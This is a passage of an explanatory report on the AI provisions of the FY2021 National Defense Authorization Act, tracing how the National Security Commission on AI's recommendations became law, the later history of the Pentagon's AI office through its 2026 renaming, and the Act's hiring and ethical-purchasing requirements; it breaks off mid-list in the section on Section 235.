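# The AI provisions of the FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI

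## How did the commission's recommendations become law?

The William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021 (the Act) is a United States defense policy law that Congress enacted on January 1, 2021, over President Donald Trump's veto. Most of it concerns weapons, troops and bases, but it also contains two sets of provisions on artificial intelligence (AI), which few US laws specifically addressed at the time. The first set covers the Pentagon's AI office, AI staff and ethical purchasing, and comes mostly from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the commission), a temporary advisory body that Congress had created in 2018. The second set, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act), created civilian AI bodies and programs and originated separately.

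A National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Towell (2021) explained in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, that an NDAA does not itself give the Pentagon money to spend. Separate appropriations laws provide the money, and the sums in the NDAA do not bind them, though they have been a reliable guide to what Congress wants. The FY2021 Act authorized $731.6 billion. A provision that changes who reports to whom can therefore take effect as soon as it is law, while a new program may have to wait until appropriators fund it.

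The NDAA appeals to anyone with a proposal because Congress has enacted one every year since 1961. In December 2020, Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told the House that the FY2021 bill was the only conference report (a final text agreed between the two chambers) members would vote on that session, and perhaps the only one in two years, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020).

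When the commission began work, the Pentagon already had a central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). It had established the JAIC in June 2018 to spread the use of AI through the armed forces, partly by drawing on commercial suppliers. The JAIC was small by Pentagon standards. Its budget request for fiscal 2021 was $290 million, up from $242 million the year before.

### Who sat on the commission

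Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, introduced a bill to create a national AI commission on March 20, 2018. Congress included the proposal in that year's NDAA, which Trump signed on August 13, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). Section 1051 of that law directed the commission to advise the president and Congress on developing AI for national security and defense. Its subjects included research investment, the workforce, military risk, ethics and data standards.

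The charter provided for about $5 million a year and a staff of 26, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Four other commissioners held senior jobs at large technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. Others came from universities, government and investment, including Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, and José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University. The nominators came from both parties. Smith chose Horvitz, and Greg Walden, a Republican committee chairman, chose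 Jassy, according to NSCAI.

### Advice timed to the legislative calendar

The commission's final report was due in March 2021, too late for the fiscal 2021 NDAA, so its members decided to release recommendations earlier. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that Congress was then considering authorizations and appropriations for fiscal 2021, and that the commission would release proposals each quarter as its members became confident in them. The commission coordinated this plan with the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The March 2020 memo also included a funding table and an appendix of draft legislative language that congressional offices could use as a starting point.

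The memo covered seven areas:

- On research, the commission wanted to double non-defense AI funding to $2 billion in fiscal 2021, and to study and pilot a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.
- For the Pentagon, it proposed that the JAIC's director report directly to the secretary of defense. It also proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, with the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking national intelligence official as joint chairs.
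- The workforce proposals were the most numerous. They included AI courses for human resources staff, hiring on the strength of a portfolio instead of a résumé, part-time posts for professors in government laboratories, and a test of computational thinking in the military entrance exam.
- On hardware, the commission asked for a national microelectronics strategy and more research money, along with steps to speed up 5G networks.
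- Work with allies would begin with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- The ethics proposals dealt with training, record-keeping that would let auditors trace how a system was built, and a check on whether agencies had enough expertise to buy AI responsibly.
- The seventh area, foreign threats, went to Congress and the executive branch in a classified annex.

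In July the commissioners unanimously approved 35 more recommendations, as reported in Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. Some were much more ambitious than the March set. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* proposed a national academy to train digital specialists for government and a part-time reserve corps of technologists. The commissioners also wanted the U.S. government to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. The rest of the memo covered Pentagon laboratories and AI testing, military and office uses of AI, the State Department's organization, and a framework for applying ethical principles.

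NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) added another 66 recommendations in October. They included a White House technology council, large awards for individual AI researchers, and a Pentagon fund to move promising prototypes from the laboratory into use. Both chambers had already passed their defense bills, so the October proposals could enter the Act only in the final negotiations. Some proposals went beyond the FY2021 Act, such as a request for $5 million in fiscal 2022 for an Army program to train AI and data specialists.

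### From the House bill to the override

The March memo arrived in time for James Langevin and Stefanik to sponsor 11 amendments based on it. Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee responsible for emerging technology, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. Smith supported the amendments, as did Mac Thornberry, the full committee's senior Republican, after whom Congress named the Act. At a September 2020 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Langevin said that most of the 11 concerned the workforce.

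The commissioners used that hearing to lobby on the differences between the House and Senate bills. In their *Joint Written Testimony* (2020), Schmidt, Work and colleagues backed the House provision on the JAIC's reporting line and now accepted that the secretary might delegate the role to the deputy secretary. They also liked the House's task force to plan the NAIRR. They were less satisfied with the House's version of the steering committee because it left out the intelligence agencies, and linking those agencies to the Pentagon had been a central purpose of the proposal. The House bill already contained the Initiative Act, while a Senate amendment contained separate measures on AI research, standards and scholarships.

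Negotiators from the two chambers then wrote a single text, which ran to 4,517 pages by the count in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). Langevin later said that the first-quarter package had yielded 13 provisions in the Act, two more than the House bill had carried. Towell recorded the votes:

| Stage | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
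| Each chamber's own bill, July 2020 | 295–125 | 86–14 |
| Conference report | 335–78, one present (December 8) | 84–13 (December 11) |
| Override of the December 23 veto | 322–87 (December 28) | 81–13 (January 1, 2021) |

The debate over the bill was mostly about issues other than AI. Smith told the House that the bill adopted proposals from a group "led by Eric Schmidt and Bob Work" and that the Pentagon was far behind in using new technology. Trump objected to a process for renaming bases that honored Confederate officers and to limits on his power to withdraw troops from Europe, Africa and South Korea. He also wanted Congress to revise Section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934, which protects internet companies from many lawsuits over what they host or remove, but the negotiators had left that out. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said in the House debate that he shared the president's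 concerns about Section 230 but thought the subject needed a separate bill and vote.

None of the objections in Towell's account of the veto concerns AI. A dispute over AI would have been surprising, since the administration's own budget that year had proposed doubling non-defense AI research by 2022. The AI provisions nearly failed with the bill for unrelated reasons, and they became law when a two-thirds majority in each chamber overrode the veto, mostly for reasons other than AI.

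### How many recommendations did Congress enact?

The commission's own figure is 19. WIRED attributed that number to the commission in November 2021, and Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave it to the AI newsletter The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). In September 2021, the commission gave the figure as "over 19", according to ExecutiveGov.

Langevin's 13 is compatible with this because he counted only provisions of the Act that grew out of the March package, while the commission counted recommendations from any of its memos, wherever they ended up in the law. Rigler's examples included tests of recruits' computational thinking and AI training for human resources departments, which fit Langevin's package. They also included funding for non-defense AI research, which looks more like the Initiative Act, so the commission was probably taking some credit for a bill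 that had its own sponsors. That funding was also only authorized. Neither article listed the 19, and provisions and recommendations need not match one to one. For example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), a similar body for cybersecurity, counted 27 provisions in the same Act that drew on 25 of its recommendations.

WIRED reported that one law included 19 of the commission's recommendations. The Batch, citing WIRED, reported that lawmakers had written the commission's advice into "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. That figure does not appear in the WIRED article, which also says that the United States has few laws on AI. "Over 190" is most likely a typo for "over 19", and The Batch's own article gives the correct 19 a few lines later.

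The commission had made more than 80 recommendations by mid-September 2020 and issued 66 more in October. If the two totals do not overlap, the 19 that Congress enacted were roughly one in eight. That ratio is a harsh measure, because many of the proposals asked an agency to act and needed no legislation, and Congress had almost no time to consider the October ones.

The Act's semiconductor provisions are an enacted recommendation only in a loose sense. Title XCIX authorized federal incentives for making semiconductors in the United States, but its text came from a separate bill, the CHIPS for America Act. The commission endorsed that bill because it fitted its advice on microelectronics, and Schmidt and colleagues urged Congress to fund it in full. Congress did not provide the main funding, more than $50 billion, until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

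### The conflict-of-interest dispute

The commission included a senior executive from each of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which compete to sell cloud computing to customers including the Pentagon. Schmidt sat on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and later invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told WIRED that she saw "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" writing legislation from the sidelines, with hundreds of millions of dollars potentially at stake for big technology companies. Whittaker had worked at Google and helped organize protests there against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage.

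Some of the commission's advice does fit the charge. It wanted the Pentagon to build an internal AI platform on computing from "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and to automate its office work with commercial products. WIRED listed neither proposal among those enacted in the Act. Of the 19 enacted, it cited wider use of an existing exchange program to bring in technology company staff, and the JAIC's move up the hierarchy. Both could help suppliers, but only indirectly. The NAIRR is perhaps a better example for critics, since a national pool of computing power would need computers from some supplier, and the commission's final plan for it included cloud services. But the House provision that the commissioners praised in 2020 provided only for a task force to plan it.

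The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued the commission for its records and won. The commission had to release many documents, including the commissioners' ethics forms, but with details blacked out. It came to operate as a federal advisory committee, a legal status that requires it to meet in public and open its records. NSCAI's *Final Report* says the commission held five public plenary sessions, streamed online, and released more than 2,500 pages in response to information requests. The preface calls this openness one of the commission's guiding principles and does not mention the lawsuit.

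Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, answered the criticism by pointing out that most of the 15 commissioners came from outside the technology industry, that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them, and that the group had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. Schmidt's spokesperson said that Schmidt had filed the required ethics paperwork and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed it. CNBC reported, in an investigation reposted by Newsio, that Schmidt had invested in an AI logistics start-up five months after his appointment, but it found no indication that he had broken any rule. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, but that vote came after the Act had become law.

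The commission's sponsors in Congress were untroubled by its members' ties to the technology sector. At the March 2021 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Langevin acknowledged that many commissioners came from that sector, and added that the understanding of AI had begun in government defense laboratories. Stefanik said she was proud to have helped put so many of the recommendations into the Act.

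These replies establish that the commissioners were properly appointed and that no one has shown a breach of the rules. They do not really answer Whittaker's complaint that the arrangement let companies help write policy for a customer they hoped to sell to. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, made a criticism that does not depend on anyone's motives. He supported some of the commission's ideas on oversight but thought the recommendations as a whole leaned heavily toward deploying AI. He said they included no comprehensive privacy law and no concrete rights for people harmed by faulty systems.

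## What powers did the Act give the Pentagon's AI center, and what became of them?

The Act made the JAIC report directly to the Pentagon's second-ranking official and gave it access to data across the department and the power to sign its own contracts. Congress put end dates on the reporting line and the contracting power, and both dates have passed. The office has been renamed twice, and since August 2025 it has ranked one level lower in the hierarchy.

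The contracting power mattered because the JAIC had been buying through other government offices. While the bill awaited Trump's decision, the defense technology news site C4ISRNET reported that the center usually relied on the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, or on the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. In May 2020, Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who led the JAIC until that June, said the center was being slowed down because it lacked its own contracting authority.

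### A direct line to the deputy secretary, for two years

The JAIC's director originally reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer. The commission had wanted the director to report to the secretary of defense, and the job to stay with a three-star officer or someone with significant operational experience. According to C4ISRNET, Work told reporters that the director had to report to the secretary to ensure that the department's leaders drove investment in AI amid competing demands on the budget.

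Section 232 stopped one step short of that. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, required the director to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years from enactment, until January 1, 2023. The deputy secretary could extend the arrangement by notifying the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before the period ended, without needing Congress's approval. The commissioners had already accepted that the deputy might take on the role, so the two-year limit was probably the larger concession. Section 232 set no requirement for the director's rank or experience.

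The same section required the secretary to issue regulations by the end of June 2021, within 180 days, on access to data, which AI developers need and the military services mostly hold. At a minimum, the regulations had to let the director "discover, access, share, and appropriately reuse" data and models from anywhere in the department. Section 232 also required the Pentagon's designated senior AI official to develop standard data formats and to sign agreements with each part of the department on using its data and models. An earlier law had required that official to carry out such duties only "to the degree practicable", and Congress removed that qualification.

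Congress later granted broader powers. The law firm Perkins Coie called Section 1521 of the FY2024 NDAA an extraordinarily broad grant of authority because it let the JAIC's successor obtain "access and control" of any data that a Pentagon component used. The same law created a council to oversee the office.

The JAIC was supposed to deliver AI tools directly to the forces and keep projects from conflicting with one another, but Section 232 did not put it in sole charge of military AI. The secretary also had to assign AI responsibilities to the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, and to at least one official in each military department.

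### How Section 808 worked

The contracting power came from the House bill. The Senate had no similar provision and accepted the House's after changes to the details, according to the negotiators' note in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, a page on a federal contracting reference site. The enacted version worked as follows:

1. The secretary had to delegate to the JAIC's director the contracting powers of the head of an agency, which the law otherwise gives to officials such as the secretaries of the Army and Navy. The delegation covered "appropriate acquisition activities" of the center.
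2. The director's staff had to include an acquisition executive, who would supervise purchases and negotiate agreements with other parts of the Pentagon to take up the center's technology. This person answered to the director for delivering quickly, and to the under secretary for acquisition on purchasing matters.
3. The secretary had to provide at least 10 full-time employees with experience in fields such as contracting, software development and cost analysis. They had to come from the Pentagon's existing staff.
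4. Before anyone used the authority, the secretary had to send the defense committees a plan and then wait 30 days. The plan had to describe the intended purchases, the oversight of the acquisition executive, and the staff and tools the center would need through September 2025.
5. The director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts, in each of fiscal years 2021 to 2025.
6. By March 15, 2022, the secretary had to demonstrate a working capability that the center had delivered under the authority. The demonstration had to cover how the center had set the requirements, tested the product and handed it to its users.
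7. On October 1, 2025, the authority expired. Contracts signed before then could run to their end.

This was more a trial than a permanent transfer of power. The $75 million was a limit on spending from money the JAIC already had, and equaled about a quarter of the center's budget request for fiscal 2021. The 10 employees had to come from other Pentagon offices and did not add to the department's payroll.

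Outside analysts still expected the provision to help. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told C4ISRNET that a team could have a good solution to a need but no available contract to buy it, and that setting one up could take years. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security thought the authority would give small and nontraditional companies a better chance against established contractors.

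### The advisory board, the steering committee and the reports

Section 233 required the secretary to appoint a board of advisors for the JAIC, drawn from universities and companies. The House bill had called it a "Board of Directors", according to the table of contents reproduced by Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking site, but the enacted board had no power to direct the center. It advised on strategy, ethics, the workforce and hardware purchases, and was to carry out long-range studies. It had to meet at least once a quarter and send Congress a yearly report through September 2024. Section 233 set no deadline for appointing the members and, as enacted, no end date for the board.

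Section 236, on the steering committee for emerging technology, departed furthest from the commission's advice. It left out the co-chair the commission had wanted from the intelligence agencies. It also made the committee optional by providing that the secretary of defense "may establish" it. The members, including the under secretary for intelligence and security and anyone the secretary added, all had to be Pentagon officials.

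The committee was meant to write a strategy for emerging technology, assess what adversaries were investing in, and recommend changes to weapons programs and to the guidance that shapes the services' budgets. It would cover technologies including AI, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons, and biotechnology. But the Act did not require the secretary of defense to set up the committee, and the section authorizing it expired on October 1, 2024.

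Section 231 expanded a twice-yearly report on the JAIC that Congress already received. The report now had to cover the Pentagon's work on technical standards for AI, including any part it played in international standards bodies. It also had to describe the next job of each service member who had recently finished an assignment at the JAIC and, once a year, analyze whether time at the center had harmed careers. Lawmakers evidently worried that ambitious officers would avoid the JAIC if the services did not reward them for going there.

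Section 234 resembles the commission's proposal to automate Pentagon office work with commercial products. The section required the secretary of defense to find at least five uses for existing AI systems in areas such as personnel, auditing and financial management. The under secretary for research and engineering would then run pilot projects with commercially available technology, in coordination with the JAIC's director, and the Pentagon would brief Congress by October 1, 2021.

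### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The JAIC kept its name for less than 14 months after the Act became law. On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with an office known by the same initials, CDAO. The new office would absorb the JAIC entirely and bring in the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the Pentagon's chief data office "in one form or another", according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021). On February 1, 2022, further memos set out its duties, including AI strategy and policy, shared digital infrastructure, and spreading proven tools across the department.

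Hicks's memo made the CDAO the JAIC's "successor organization" and had it report directly to the deputy secretary, citing the law that Section 232 had amended. Hicks later described the aim as an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). But the Act had already required the direct reporting line since January 2021.

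The CDAO lost its direct reporting line on August 14, 2025, when Steve Feinberg, then deputy secretary, placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion". In his memo, Feinberg described it as a way to put AI strategy, development and use under one official and to tie research more closely to deployment, and he promised to preserve the office's statutory responsibilities.

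The latest change affected only the name. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and on November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). According to the announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since 2025.) Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

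| From | Name | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | JAIC | Chief information officer |
| January 2021 | JAIC | Deputy secretary, as Section 232 required |
| February 2022 | CDAO | Deputy secretary |
| August 2025 | CDAO | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| November 2026 | SIO | No change announced |

### Did the Act's powers pass to the new offices?

Congress wrote Sections 232 and 233 so that they would still apply if the JAIC were replaced, defining it as the center established in June 2018 "or any successor to such Center". Hicks had designated the CDAO as the successor, so the rules on reporting, data access and the advisory board continued to apply to it. They also cover the SIO, which is the same office under another name. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order on terminology does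 not change existing AI regulations without legislation from Congress.

Section 808 does not mention a successor to the center. It uses the definition of the center in Section 260(c) of the FY2020 NDAA, so the contracting power could pass automatically to a successor only if that earlier law allowed it. The Pentagon transferred the power explicitly in one of the February 2022 memos, which gave the CDAO the existing authorities of the offices it had absorbed, including the acquisition authority that Congress had given the JAIC.

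Whether the deputy secretary formally renewed the reporting line is harder to establish. The CDAO kept reporting to the deputy secretary for more than two and a half years after the two-year period ended, but that could have happened with or without a renewal. If Hicks notified Congress by early December 2022, then under Section 232 the director "shall continue" to report to the deputy, with no later end date, and Feinberg's 2025 decision is hard to reconcile with the text. If Hicks did not, the requirement lapsed on January 1, 2023, and Feinberg was free to end the arrangement.

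The Congressional Research Service seems to have assumed that the requirement had lapsed. It suggested that Congress could direct the Pentagon to adopt a particular reporting structure for the CDAO, which would be an odd suggestion if one were already required. It pointed to the Defense Innovation Unit, which had also reported to the under secretary for research and engineering for a time. Senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence", and in the FY2024 NDAA Congress made the unit's director report directly to the secretary, as the commission had wanted for the JAIC.

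In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed updating the older law that Section 232 amended. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have put the CDAO, by name, in charge of the Pentagon's AI activities and added preparations for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. The name would have been out of date within five months, but the amendment also covered any successor official the secretary might designate. It would not have changed whom the office reports to.

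### A procurement office in the third year

The contracting power took a long time to put into practice. According to its briefing slides on plans for fiscal 2024, the CDAO opened its own procurement office on November 30, 2023, almost three years after the Act became law. By then, 22 months remained of the five fiscal years that Section 808 covered. The slides do not identify the first contract or the capability that the Pentagon was supposed to demonstrate by March 2022. That deadline fell six weeks after the CDAO took over the JAIC's authority, so an on-time demonstration would probably have relied on contracting staff elsewhere in the Pentagon.

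By then the cap was also small relative to the office's budget request. The CDAO requested about $667 million for fiscal 2024 across three research and development budget lines, according to figures in *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker*, a Federation of American Scientists guide (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023). Section 808 would have let it put at most about a ninth of that into new contracts.

The office listed both "execute" and "expand" among its goals for the authority that year. The House version of the FY2024 NDAA would have raised the yearly cap to $125 million and extended the authority from 2025 to 2029, according to Kaushik and colleagues. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, shows the higher cap in the House bill but no counterpart in the Senate bill.

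The House proposal was Section 827 in the committee's bill and Section 826 in CSET's list. The enacted Section 827 came from the Senate and covers a method of tracking the cost and schedule of contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Negotiators often renumber sections, so this alone does not prove that they dropped the House's text. But the $125 million cap and the 2029 date are best treated as proposals, and the limits in the Act as the rule.

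On that reading, the office lost its Section 808 authority on October 1, 2025, seven weeks after it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary. It could still buy through other agencies, as the JAIC had done, and existing contracts could continue.

### A central office or the military services?

Shanahan has made the bluntest case for a strong central office. Responding to the 2025 move, he said that when the Pentagon takes an office away from the deputy secretary, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Sheppard had argued similarly in 2020, saying that the JAIC's new place on the organization chart would show that AI remained important whatever the incoming administration changed. A central office also needs someone above the services to settle disputes when it wants them to share their budgets or data.

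Supporters of the 2025 move replied that the office gained more from being close to the Pentagon's researchers and engineers. CDAO (2025) announced that the move would accelerate the use of AI across the department. In May 2026 CDAO's acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, said the move had created "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes was defending his superiors' decision, so his view is weak evidence, though he was in a position to know how long approvals took.

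There is also a case for leaving more of the work to the services, since they operate the weapons, know the problems and have to use the product. The JAIC's history gives this some support. Michael Groen, the Marine Corps general who succeeded Shanahan, said in late 2020 that the center had at first built technologies "and then tried to find a market for them", and he wanted it to start from the services' problems instead. The services were also running their own AI projects. For fiscal 2024 the Air Force requested about $119 million for one program on autonomous aircraft, well above the CDAO's yearly limit for new contracts under Section 808.

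The services can build AI for their own missions while a central office handles shared data, standards and common software, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Section 232 divided the work roughly along those lines. The difficulty is coordination. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found fault with it and recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance to improve collaboration and manage fragmentation among its AI organizations. CSET noted that the House then proposed requiring the Pentagon to certify that it had issued the guidance.

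There is little evidence of what the office itself has achieved. GAO separately reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically. The Pentagon agreed. This suggests the Pentagon could have learned more from its AI contracts, but the review did not audit the CDAO. House authorizers showed some doubt about the office's plans in 2023, when they proposed cutting $40 million from its largest budget line for "insufficient justification", but Senate authorizers approved the full request.

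In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could ask GAO to compare how different reporting structures affect the Pentagon's ability to field AI. Harrigan's amendment would have required the Pentagon to assess the office's performance and identify specific deficiencies.

The office now discloses less about itself. Vincent reported that by late November 2026 the SIO's website named only two officials, Mapes and Cameron Stanley, who runs the office. Earlier versions had listed more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the office's main software for battlefield awareness and command, which the services had been adopting rapidly that year.

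## What did the Act require on AI hiring and ethical purchasing, and was it done?

The Act's hiring and purchasing provisions applied to the whole Pentagon but required less than its rules for the JAIC. They called mostly for training, reviews, pilot projects and briefings. The Pentagon does use faster hiring procedures for AI jobs. But in 2023 it had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and as far as its auditors knew in September 2025, it had not finished identifying its AI staff.

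### Five hiring proposals in the House bill

The commission blamed personnel offices for much of the Pentagon's difficulty in hiring AI specialists. It described a "hiring triangle" of personnel staff, technical experts and organizational leaders. Personnel staff had most of the discretion, though many could not judge a programmer's résumé. The Pentagon had told some celebrated hackers and AI specialists that they were underqualified.

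Résumés were a poor guide to AI expertise. Carnegie Mellon University offered a degree in AI, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Washington, which also had top-ranked programs, did not. Some leading specialists had no degree at all. Security clearances further delayed hiring. The responsible agency hoped to cut the wait for a top secret clearance to 80 days, but the commission thought even that might be too slow to compete with private employers.

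The House Armed Services Committee took up Stefanik's package of the commission's recommendations on July 1, 2020, according to an amendment log from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020). The committee's text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), followed five of the workforce proposals closely:

| Proposal | Commission, March 2020 | House bill, July 2020 |
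|---|---|---|
| AI training for personnel officers and hiring managers | 20% certified in the first year, then 10 points more each year up to 80% | Section 242: the same schedule |
| Unclassified workspaces for staff awaiting clearance | For AI staff, at major commands and research facilities | Section 243: guidance covering all staff awaiting clearance, "to the extent practicable" |
| Hiring on portfolios of work | A pilot in at least one major office or command | Section 244: a pilot in at least one major command of each military department |
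| Self-directed online AI courses | A 72-hour pass for troops or eight hours' leave for civilians, once a quarter | Section 245: rewards that could include a 24-hour pass or up to eight hours' leave |
| Part-time posts for professors | At least 10, including five for AI researchers | Section 246: the same minimums in the first year, with students as assistants |

The House bill was narrower than the commission's plan. The five sections covered only the Pentagon, while the commission wanted other agencies, such as the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, to adopt most of these measures too. The commission had also proposed sums for some of the measures, including $2.5 million for training personnel officers and $20 million for the Pentagon's online courses, but the five sections didn't specify any.

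Four of the five House proposals appear to have become law in some form, as Sections 246 to 249 of the Act. They include the training, which the commission's former spokesperson listed as enacted. It is less certain whether the proposal for unclassified workspaces was enacted. House and Senate negotiators often change numbers and deadlines, so the table, which shows what the House wanted, may not match what the Pentagon had to do.

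The commission had warned against adopting the proposals piecemeal. It thought portfolio reviews would be "ineffective and potentially harmful" unless technical experts had a larger role in hiring and personnel staff learned to read a portfolio.

### Section 1751 and direct hiring

Section 1751 aimed to improve the Pentagon's use of direct hiring, which lets an agency fill a civilian job without some of the steps that competitive hiring requires. The Pentagon already had this power for some jobs. According to Stanford HAI, the secretary of defense had 180 days, until June 30, 2021, to review the Pentagon's guidance on direct hiring for AI, data science and software staff. If needed, the secretary was also to issue new guidance that made organizational leaders take more responsibility for the results of civilian hiring.

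This is close to the commission's third workforce recommendation, which asked the secretary for a memorandum with the same aim. The commission was blunter, saying that personnel departments "should not be in charge of selecting AI practitioners" and that technical staff should choose their own colleagues. It also wanted each organization to report how long hiring took, which hiring powers it used and what part experts played.

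GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), an audit of the Pentagon's AI workforce, is the best evidence on what followed. Officials from the Army, the Air Force and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, among others, told the auditors that they used direct hiring to recruit AI staff. The Air Force recommended it in its documents as a good practice for hard-to-fill jobs. The Pentagon also used incentives. The Air Force, for example, would repay up to $30,000 of a graduate's student loans in return for three years' service.

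These accounts show that parts of the Pentagon used direct hiring, but not that Section 1751 led them to use it more. Some of the powers predate the Act. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, later approved direct hiring for certain AI jobs at all agencies. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) traced that decision to an executive order.

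### Counting the AI workforce

The Pentagon would have needed to know who its AI staff were to tell whether hiring had improved. In September 2021, three months after the Section 1751 deadline, the JAIC analyzed interviews with 16 Pentagon organizations. Eleven said the lack of a definition of the AI workforce was one reason they had not begun to develop strategies for it.

The JAIC then surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, and 93 of 110 replied. More than a quarter were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve planning and logistics. The others included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The survey was too small to represent the whole department, but it suggests that counting only people with "AI" or "computer" in their job titles would miss many people who do AI work.

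The Pentagon next defined five AI work roles, each with its own tasks and skills, and added them to its framework for cyber jobs in September 2022. GAO found that it had not taken the further steps of marking these roles in its personnel databases, setting qualifications for them and updating its workforce guidance. Nor had it assigned responsibility for those steps or set a timeline. GAO made three recommendations, with which the Pentagon partially agreed:

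- The first was to assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to finish the necessary actions by the end of March 2027.
- The second was to set a timeline. The Pentagon said it would mark the work roles in its databases by September 2026, but that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full.
- The third was to bring the department's personnel plan into line with its wider strategy. The plan for fiscal 2024 and 2025 added pilot projects for recruiting AI staff, with measures such as the time taken to hire them. GAO considered this recommendation partially addressed because the Pentagon's plans still used inconsistent terms, including "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

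All three were still open in September 2025, more than four years after the Section 1751 deadline, and GAO noted that the Pentagon had sent no further information. The Pentagon may well have hired good people faster in the meantime, but without a reliable count it could not show this across the department.

A year after the Act, Congress required the Pentagon to provide reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations, according to AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*. These had to cover what the department was doing about the recommendations and the funding for each activity.

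### What Section 235 asked about ethical purchasing

The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, ten months before the Act. They require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Roughly, this means that people remain accountable for a system and try to limit unintended bias, others can audit how it was made, it has passed tests for defined uses, and operators can shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

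Applying such principles to a purchase takes particular expertise. An AI model learns from examples, such as labeled images of submarines, rather than following instructions that programmers wrote, and it may behave unexpectedly once in use. A buyer therefore needs to ask where the examples came from, how the supplier tested the model and who will monitor it later. Some of these questions are legal or ethical as well as technical.

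Section 235 required the secretary of defense to find out whether the Pentagon could do this. By June 30, 2021, the secretary had to assess whether it had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that any AI it acquired was "ethically and responsibly developed". According to the text in AGORA, the assessment also had to consider:

- whether people in the relevant jobs had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to advise on purchases;
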